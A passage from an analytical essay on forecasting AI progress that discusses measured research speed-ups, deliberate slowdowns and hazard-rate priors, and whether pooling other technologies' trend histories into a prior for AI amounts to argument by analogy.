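of what it was, so research would go 1.8 times as fast. Most of the remaining time would go into work that AI hadn't sped up.

OpenAI's measurements show uneven gains. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for running models. Gains in judgment may come even more slowly. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has worked best where software can check the answer, and is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a new research direction.

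Whether the acceleration continues depends on a race between AI's help and the rising difficulty of research. Let A stand for the ability of AI systems. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to A^λ because AI systems do more of it, while each further percentage gain in A takes effort in proportion to A^β. Then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of people and chips. If λ is smaller, AI's help raises the growth rate for a time, but progress still slows unless companies keep adding people and computing power.

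METR's result doesn't show which case applies. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period, so AI assistance could have doubled the pace even if it couldn't sustain that pace alone. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. McCandlish says METR found that AI couldn't make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could increase further.

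Other technologies are weak evidence about how much AI will speed up its own progress, because most of them do not contribute to their own improvement. Chemists do not use polystyrene to invent better polystyrene, for example. Computers are a partial exception, since engineers design chips with software that runs on earlier chips. Growth in computing did speed up over the twentieth century, but many other things changed over that time. Forecasters should include the speed-up in AI as a higher drift and use direct measurements, such as METR's, to estimate how much higher.

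### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies or governments could also decide to slow AI down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR was studying Anthropic at the time and found it moving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the call had not yet visibly slowed the company.

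Safety thresholds could interrupt an AI trend. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A deliberate slowdown belongs mainly in the hazard rate, because it would be decided on a particular date. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance each year of a binding limit on AI development, the chance of two years without one is 81%. If the trend has an 87% chance of lasting two years when only other risks are counted, as in the previous section's example, adding the risk of a limit lowers that chance to 70%. This assumes that the two risks are independent, which is doubtful, since faster progress would probably make a limit more likely.

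Short pauses would make much less difference. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a three-month pause leaves it about 26% lower than it would have been. If it doubles every four months, the pause leaves it 41% lower. Both reductions are small compared with the ranges above. A year's pause would divide the time horizon by 3.3 on the slower trend and by 8 on the faster one, unless researchers caught up afterwards.

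The 53 technologies provide very little evidence about slowdowns of this type. Farmer and Lafond mention that the cost of making electricity cleaner and safer has affected the price of coal and nuclear power. But their test for improvement removed nuclear power, probably the most relevant case in the original database, from the hindcasts.

A slowdown might also be hard to recognise. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR reported on them. If a company trains its models on schedule but releases them later, a chart of public models will show slower growth while AI capabilities continue to grow as before. Forecasters should decide in advance whether they are predicting the capabilities of public models or of all models, including unreleased ones.

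### How far the prior moves other forecasts

The prior's effect on a forecast depends mostly on how far ahead the forecast extends. The illustrative hazard rates from the previous section average 10% a year across technologies. With these rates, a trend that has already lasted seven years would be broken for t²/(27 + t) years during the next t years, averaged over all outcomes. This is seven weeks over two years and 2.7 years over ten.

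To see the largest plausible effect, suppose that every break is a slowdown to a tenth of the old drift, similar to what happened to clock speeds. The forecasts then become:

| Years ahead | Growth if the trend continues | Geometric average with breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11-fold | 10-fold |
| 5 | 450-fold | 190-fold |
| 10 | 200,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the prior makes almost no difference over two years. Over ten years it lowers the forecast by a factor of about 20, which is equivalent to a delay of two and a half years at the long-run pace. The error formula's ranges already include the effect of breaks, so this calculation is an alternative to the formula and not a further adjustment.

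A prior of this type therefore barely changes forecasts about the next year, because the illustrative hazard rates give the trend a 7% chance of breaking in that time. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress by modelling its causes, responded to METR's findings by saying he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. The history of solar panels and transistors will not settle whether he is right, so people who disagree with him need to argue about what AI systems can do now and how much they speed up research.

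Those arguments are about measurement as much as about trends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks progress at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Naam finds OpenAI's agents far behind the same scenario on real research tasks. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz compares the speed of research, while Naam compares the length of tasks that agents complete reliably. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so people who follow the field closely have been surprised too.

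The prior matters more for forecasts that depend on several more years of growing inputs. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, noted that the human brain shows that some learning algorithm can reach human-level ability with computing power that AI developers already have. To estimate how much computation it will take to find such an algorithm, he put the total used so far at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations and took 10⁴⁵ as an upper limit, based on what evolution could have used. If every order of magnitude in between is equally likely, and the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is roughly 3 in 15, or 20%.

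Erdil halved the 20% estimate to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. His calculation does not use AI's past rate of progress, so a prior on AI capability trends would not change it directly. But it assumes that computation will grow a thousandfold, which is itself an extrapolation. If computation grew by only 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of three, the 20% would become 10%. A base rate for how long investment booms last would be more useful for judging this assumption than one for how long costs keep falling.

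Erdil also thinks that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, because tasks it cannot do at all have no trend to extend. His example is a 2016 list of AI's main abilities, which did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. A record of 53 cost series has the same limitation, because each series begins only after the product exists.

Expert surveys, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, are harder to adjust. They often ask when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and the answers can change greatly with the wording. To apply a prior about trends, we would need to know what time horizon counts as general intelligence. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that a line that has been steady for many years often continues for another year or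 two, but objects that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which real-world ability. An error in that judgment can easily outweigh the prior. If one forecaster thinks general intelligence requires a one-month horizon and another thinks it requires a hundred-year horizon, their thresholds differ by a factor of 1,200, or about six years at the long-run pace.

None of these forecasts bases its probability of a trend break on how often trends in other technologies have broken. Alexander's use of the Lindy rule comes closest, but it relies on the age of AI's own trend. Forecasters who model causes do use evidence from other industries to estimate particular quantities, such as how quickly research gets harder. This may be a better use of the evidence, because the measured fall in the chip industry's research productivity can be used directly to estimate β, whereas an average hazard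 rate combines every possible cause of a slowdown into one number.

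## Whether pooling is analogy under another name

Some people reject every historical precedent for advanced AI, including nuclear weapons, electricity, the Industrial Revolution and the evolution of the human brain. They think people mostly choose the comparison that suits the forecast they already had. So they extrapolate AI's own data instead, for example by extending a line through METR's time horizons. This seems to compare AI only with itself.

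Such a person would see a prior from solar panels and transistors as a step backwards. If the history of solar panels is evidence about AI, it is hard to see why the history of nuclear weapons isn't. The statistics may even make things worse, because a 13% chance of a break within two years looks like a measurement, which makes it harder to dispute than the claim that AI is like solar power. A large collection of ordinary cases can also be useless for predicting an extraordinary one. In 1938 someone could have plotted a century of improvement in explosives and learned almost nothing about the atomic bomb. Measurements of atomic masses were a far better guide, because they showed how much energy a uranium nucleus would release if it split.

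### Arguments from analogy

In an argument from analogy, we know that two things are alike in some respects and that one of them has a further property, and we infer that the other has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the better-known thing the *source* and the other the *target*. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. With the Earth as his source and the other planets as his targets, he concluded that they might well have living creatures too.

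Philosophers have found no general rule for how much support such an argument gives. Counting similarities does not work, because many similarities are irrelevant. In Peter Achinstein's example, "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties for swans as "has the same length as" has for line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of one length to do so. Counting differences fails for the same reason. Solar panels have to survive hail and AI models do not, but this has no obvious bearing on how long either will keep improving.

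### Exchangeability

Pooling also needs a link between the technologies. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti described that link as *exchangeability*, and Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, gives a precise definition. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the trend in technology i breaks within ten years and 0 if it lasts. The outcomes are exchangeable for a forecaster if

P(X₁ = e₁, …, Xₙ = eₙ) = P(X₁ = e_σ(1), …, Xₙ = e_σ(n))

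for every possible list of results e₁, …, eₙ and every reordering σ of that list. In other words, swapping the labels changes no probability. A forecaster who considers solar panels, transistors and AI exchangeable must think it exactly as likely that only AI's trend will break as that only solar's will.

De Finetti's representation theorem shows that such beliefs can be modeled as random draws from an urn. For 61 technologies, one of which is AI, there are 62 urns with 61 balls each. The first urn has no balls marked "break", the next has one, and so on up to 61. The forecaster picks an urn, using whatever probabilities she likes, and then draws the balls at random, one for each technology. Her opinion about how common breaks are affects only the choice of urn. After that, every technology has the same chance of getting any given ball.

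If she thinks all the urns are equally likely, and 12 of the other 60 trends break, the chance that AI's trend breaks is

(12 + 1) / (60 + 2) = 21%.

This is Laplace's rule of succession again, which Zabell recounts that Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived for a finite urn in 1799. The base rate of 12 in 60 becomes a forecast for AI only because the forecaster has already decided that AI is another draw from the same urn.

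Exchangeable cases can still differ greatly. A teacher with 30 anonymous exam scripts can treat them as exchangeable even if the pupils' abilities vary enormously, because she does not know whose script is whose. She can no longer do so once she sees the names. Similarly, the hierarchical models in the earlier section give each technology its own hazard rate, but assume that before looking at the records, the forecaster has no reason to expect AI's rate to be higher or lower than any other technology's.

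But forecasters already know that AI improves unusually fast, attracts huge investment and helps with its own development. Treating it as exchangeable with the other technologies means judging that none of this affects how long its trend will last. That is a judgment of relevant similarity, much like the one Reid made about planets.

More data on other technologies cannot tell us whether this judgment is right. Compare a forecaster who thinks that all 61 balls come from one urn with another who agrees about the first 60 but thinks that AI's outcome is unrelated to them. Both give the same probability to every possible result for the 60 technologies. By Bayes' rule,

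new odds = old odds × (probability of the data on one view / probability on the other),

and here the last factor is exactly 1. Whatever odds we gave to AI belonging with the others, they stay the same after 60 technologies or 6,000. Only data on AI itself could change them.

A similar dispute concerns black holes. Physicists cannot observe the faint radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted black holes would give off, so they study laboratory systems that obey equations of the same form. Some philosophers argue that detecting the equivalent radiation in the laboratory helps confirm that black holes give off radiation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes critics who reply that nobody knows whether those equations describe black holes, and more laboratory experiments would not settle that.

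### Which technologies to count

Even a forecaster who accepts comparing AI with other technologies has to decide which ones. AI can be grouped with computing technologies, with products of industrial research or with all technologies, and each grouping gives a different prior. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

Farmer and Lafond's data show how large the effect can be. Suppose AI's trend breaks and the new drift is the average for whichever class we choose. This assumption is crude, but it makes the classes easy to compare.

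| Reference class | Average drift | Doubling time after the break | A 16-hour time horizon after five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 0.47 | 18 months | 168 hours |
| All 53 technologies | 0.11 | 6 years | 28 hours |
| Chemicals | about 0.06 | 12 years | 22 hours |

Hazard rates probably differ between classes as well, though nobody seems to have measured them.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For AI that might be computing hardware, but the class has only four members in Farmer and Lafond's data. The advice also doesn't help when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other. For example, AI could belong with computing hardware or with technologies in the middle of an investment boom.

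Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have some version of this problem, including the one on which a probability is a person's degree of belief, although people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. So a forecaster who says that 13% is only her own opinion still has to decide which facts about AI that opinion should depend on.

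The problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions. A hospital that predicts recovery for thousands of patients can group them by age, diagnosis or both, and see which grouping predicts best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem in such cases but cannot solve it for a single individual, and the end of AI's current trend is likewise a single event.

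This problem has already come up in AI forecasting. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance that AI able to do virtually any mental task as well as a person would exist by 2036. He was forecasting an arrival rather than how long a trend will last, but he too based his prior on other cases, including ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build, technologies that had transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. From these he judged the chance of success in the first year of AI research to be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

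In the simplest version of his model, if that first-year chance is 1/b, the chance of success in the next t years after T years of failure is

t / (b + T + t).

This is the gamma formula from the earlier section with a = 1. AI research had been going for 64 years and 2036 was 16 years away, so the formula gives 1.5% for b = 1,000 and 9% for b = 100. Both calculations use the same 64 years of data, so the whole difference comes from the choice of comparison cases. Davidson's full model also counts researchers and computing power, and gave a central estimate of 8% and a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He says the range is so wide because choosing reference classes is highly subjective. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by a research group that studies AI trends, agrees that the choice makes a very large difference.

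### The case that pooling is analogy

On this view, the only important judgment is which class to choose, and the rest is arithmetic. People tried long ago to turn analogy into statistics. John Stuart Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they share the next one. In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod compared known properties to balls drawn at random from an urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons these attempts failed: nobody can say how many properties a thing has, and people do not choose at random which ones to mention.

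Both problems also arise when we count technologies instead of properties. Transistors and memory chips could count as two technologies or one. If the 39 chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data counted as a single technology, the average drift would roughly double. The sample also isn't random, because it favours products that succeeded.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains why an analogy is hard to treat as evidence in its own right. In Bayesian reasoning, new evidence changes a probability, but the similarities between AI and solar power are already known. Some philosophers therefore think that analogies belong in the prior. Pooling closely follows this pattern, since the data on solar panels are real evidence but affect the forecast for AI only because the forecaster's prior already connects the two technologies.

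### The case that pooling is different

A defender of pooling can point out that Reid knew of only one planet with life. He reasoned from life on the Earth to life on Mars, and had no way to estimate how much planets differ. If he had known which of fifty other planets had life, he could have calculated how often planets like the Earth are barren.

The size of the improvement is easy to calculate for drift. Let V be the variance of drifts across technologies. If we predict one technology's drift from that of another chosen at random, the expected squared error is 2V. If we use the average of n others, it is

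V · (1 + 1/n).

Pooling many technologies gives about half the squared error of a single analogy. For the 53 technologies, the typical error falls from 0.21 to 0.15. More importantly, someone with a single source cannot estimate V, and so cannot tell how far to trust the comparison.

In a hierarchical model, V determines how much weight the other technologies get. Under the heavy-tailed prior, including them lowered AI's estimated drift only from 1.22 to 1.18, whereas arguing that AI resembles solar panels would have led to a very different number.

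Unlike most arguments from one source, pooling can also be tested. We can leave out each technology in turn, predict it from the rest, and measure the error. In a review of the philosopher Paul Bartha's book on analogy, *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran writes that analogical arguments are much weaker than statistical ones. People typically use analogical arguments in areas they do not yet understand well enough for anything better. If pooling counts as statistics, it deserves more trust than the comparisons the critic rejects.

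This is a good answer to the charge that pooling merely copies a property from solar panels to AI. It does not settle whether AI is exchangeable with the other technologies. Leaving out solar panels and predicting them from the rest tests whether solar panels belong in the group, and AI might still not belong.

### Facts that could support the comparison

Even if pooling is a form of analogy, it may be a good one. Philosophers have proposed several standards for good analogies. In the 1960s Mary Hesse required that the source and target share observable features, that those features be causally connected to the property in question, and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to the source. This standard seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning.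 He was right, although he did not know the cause.

*By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha, 2009) requires an analogy to have a clear relationship in the source that could also hold in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a condition from his theory, that there be no *critical disanalogy*, which is a known difference in something the relationship depends on. The philosopher John Norton denies that any general principle makes analogies work. He thinks each one depends on a particular fact that covers both cases. For example, Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains because points of light appeared ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, as they do on mountaintops at dawn. The inference was sound because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on Earth.

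For technology trends, the best candidate for such a fact is that progress stays steady while research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up its pace. If the same is true of solar panels and AI, the comparison has a causal basis, even though a language model looks nothing like a solar panel. According to *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), an encyclopedia article by a cognitive scientist, an analogy requires the same relations to hold in both cases, whether or not the things themselves are similar.

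We can also use these standards to answer the complaint that anyone who accepts comparisons between AI and solar panels must also accept comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. A comparison can be a good guide to one property and a poor guide to another. We may learn something from the history of solar panels about how long AI will keep improving, but nothing about whether it is dangerous. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are a poor guide to the dangers of AI can therefore consistently use solar panels to estimate the hazard rate for the end of an AI trend.

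However, nobody has established the shared fact well enough to support a particular number. The cost data were not enough to separate the effect of production from the effect of time, and some trends broke for reasons specific to one technology. Clock speeds, for example, stopped rising because chips got too hot, which has no direct equivalent in software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Norton's approach works well when the underlying uniformity is obvious and gives little guidance when it is not. For AI, the evidence supports looking closely at growth in inputs, but it does not support a hazard rate of 10% a year.

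### Learning from other cases how much to trust a short record

Another possible justification comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose we have emptied many bags of marbles, and each bag held only black marbles or only white ones. If we then draw one black marble from a new bag, we can be fairly sure that the rest are black. If the earlier bags had all been mixed, we could infer very little from one marble. Goodman called a belief such as "each bag is all one colour" an *overhypothesis*, because it is a generalisation about what sort of generalisations to expect.

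The mathematics is simple if the share of black marbles in a bag follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to c. After one black marble, the chance that the next one is also black is

(c + 1) / (2c + 1).

When c is 0.05, nearly every bag is close to a single colour and the chance is 95%. When c is 5, most bags are mixed and the chance is 55%. In both cases, we learned from the earlier bags only how much to conclude from one marble, and they gave us no reason to expect black rather than white.

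Other technologies can do the same for AI, because the variation in their hazard rates determines how much we should conclude from seven unbroken years. In the earlier examples with an average rate of 10%, the chance of a break within two years ranged from 7% to 18% depending only on that variation. A critic of comparisons may find this use of other technologies easier to accept, because it concerns how informative AI's own record is. But the 10% average is still carried over from other technologies.

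*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) showed that hierarchical models can acquire such beliefs from data, such as the belief that objects with the same name usually have the same shape, which helps children learn words. The models can also learn to group categories into larger kinds, such as objects and substances. A similar model could sort technologies into kinds by how they behave, so the forecaster would not have to choose the reference class by hand.

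That would help with speed, because AI's drift already shows that it does not behave like a chemical. It would help less with how long trends last, because seven years without a break in trend would fit almost any kind of technology. Kemp and colleagues also say that learners must start with some overhypotheses, since nobody could learn anything without them. Someone modelling technologies has to supply these, including the assumption that AI could belong to a kind learned from other technologies.

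### Extrapolation needs a prior as well

The critic's own method also relies on comparisons. Anyone who extends AI's trend to 2030 must assume something about how trends behave, because METR's data fit several curves that imply very different futures. If the assumption is that steady trends usually continue, it must come from other trends, since AI's current one has not yet ended. The critic is then using a reference class too, but it consists of half-remembered examples that nobody else can check. The age-only rule also uses a reference class, and it is broader than the one the critic objected to because it treats all trends of the same age alike.

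The critic could perhaps use earlier trends within AI, but these have too few breaks to give a precise rate. The ratings of chess programs rose steadily for 34 years, and METR's time horizons have grown for seven years, with one change of pace in 2024. Together they give one break in 41 years, or 2.4% a year. With a single break, the 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 14% a year, so the chance of a break within two years could be anything from about 0.1% to 24%. Adding more benchmarks would help less than it seems, because many of them measure the same few models, built with the same computing power, so their trends would all slow down together if investment fell.

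Chess programs also raise the question of similarity. They mostly searched through possible moves, whereas a modern language model is a large neural network trained on text. Calling both "AI" does not make their trends behave alike. Chess ratings also rose partly because transistors kept getting cheaper, so a critic who uses them is still relying indirectly on the transistor trend.

The critic can stick to short forecasts, because over the next year the choice of prior hardly matters and extending AI's own trend line is sensible. But over five years, a critic who rejects all comparisons has no way to choose a hazard rate.

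### AI as a single case

This does not mean that the pooled prior is right, since AI may differ from other technologies by more than they differ from one another. Suppose technologies come in kinds. Let V be the variance of hazard rates within a kind and U the variance between the averages of different kinds. Before seeing AI's own data, our uncertainty about its hazard rate should then have a variance of

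U + V.

Data on ordinary technologies can give a good estimate of V. But if AI is the only member of its kind, they contain no information about how much that kind differs from the rest. A hierarchical model will still produce an estimate of U, but that estimate will depend mostly on the modeller's prior. Setting U to zero assumes that AI is an ordinary technology, and making it very large assumes that other technologies are irrelevant to it.

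Researchers could collect technologies that people called unprecedented at the time, such as the telegraph and the computer, and check whether their trends lasted about as long as those of earlier technologies. If they usually did, claims that a technology is unique would deserve less weight, although a critic could reply that AI is unlike those technologies too. AI's unusual speed is some reason to suspect that it is unusual in other ways, but it is not a reason to expect a longer or a shorter trend.

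### What one disanalogy changes

A forecaster who doubts that AI belongs with other technologies can put that doubt into the calculation. With the illustrative prior, the chance that AI's trend ends within two years is 13%. If the other technologies are irrelevant, one fallback is the age-only rule, which gives 22%. At even odds between the two, the chance is

0.5 × 13% + 0.5 × 22% ≈ 18%.

Even complete certainty that AI does not belong would raise the figure by only nine percentage points. Over five years the two figures are 29% and 42%, and their average is 35%.

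The even odds must describe what the forecaster believes now, after seven years without a break. She can't start with even odds in 2019 and update them, because the age-only rule gives no meaningful probability to the years that have already passed. Taken literally as a prior in 2019, the rule would have made an immediate break certain.

The fallback also doesn't have to be the age-only rule. Someone who thinks AI is different because it is unusually durable would use a lower figure, and mixing that in would reduce the 13%. To turn the objection that "AI is not like solar panels" into a forecast, the person making it has to explain what to expect instead.

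When the forecaster knows which difference matters, a covariate is better than a mixture weight. She can then change the hazard rate directly:

| Effect of the difference on AI's hazard rate | Chance of a break within 2 years |
|---|---|
| Halves it | 8% |
| No effect | 13% |
| Doubles it | 20% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 33% |

The differences between AI and other technologies, even if there are many, may not all affect the hazard rate in the same direction. AI's enormous need for capital may make its trend more fragile, while its contribution to its own research may make it more durable. If there were nine independent differences, each equally likely to multiply or divide the hazard rate by 1.5, together they would typically raise or lower it by a factor of about 3.4, but nobody could say which. Such a list should make us less certain of the 13%, but it doesn't justify replacing it with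 a particular higher or lower number.

### Differences that matter more

A disanalogy changes a forecast much more when it comes with a specific mechanism. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be an ordinary technology or to run out of some essential input next year. If running out would give a 90% chance of a break, her overall probability of a break is about 52% instead of 18%. The atomic bomb was a case of this kind. Physicists in 1939 doubted that the history of explosives applied to uranium, and they also had measurements from which they could calculate what uranium would do.

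It also matters a lot whether the difference changes the direction of a break. Most technologies do not help improve themselves, so their history contains few accelerations of the kind AI might produce. To see the largest plausible effect, suppose that any break in AI's trend happens immediately and either cuts the drift to a tenth of its long-run value or multiplies it by 1.9, the factor METR estimated at Anthropic.

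| Chance of a break | Direction | Average growth in two years (geometric) |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Slowdown | 8.6-fold |
| 18% | Slowdown | 7.8-fold |
| 22% | Slowdown | 7.0-fold |
| 18% | Acceleration | 17-fold |

The forecast changes at most from 8.6-fold to 7.0-fold growth depending on whether AI belongs with the other technologies. Keeping the chance of a break at 18% but changing its direction more than doubles the forecast. So a critic who thinks solar panels are a bad guide to AI would do better to argue about what happens when AI systems do AI research than about whether AI is unique.
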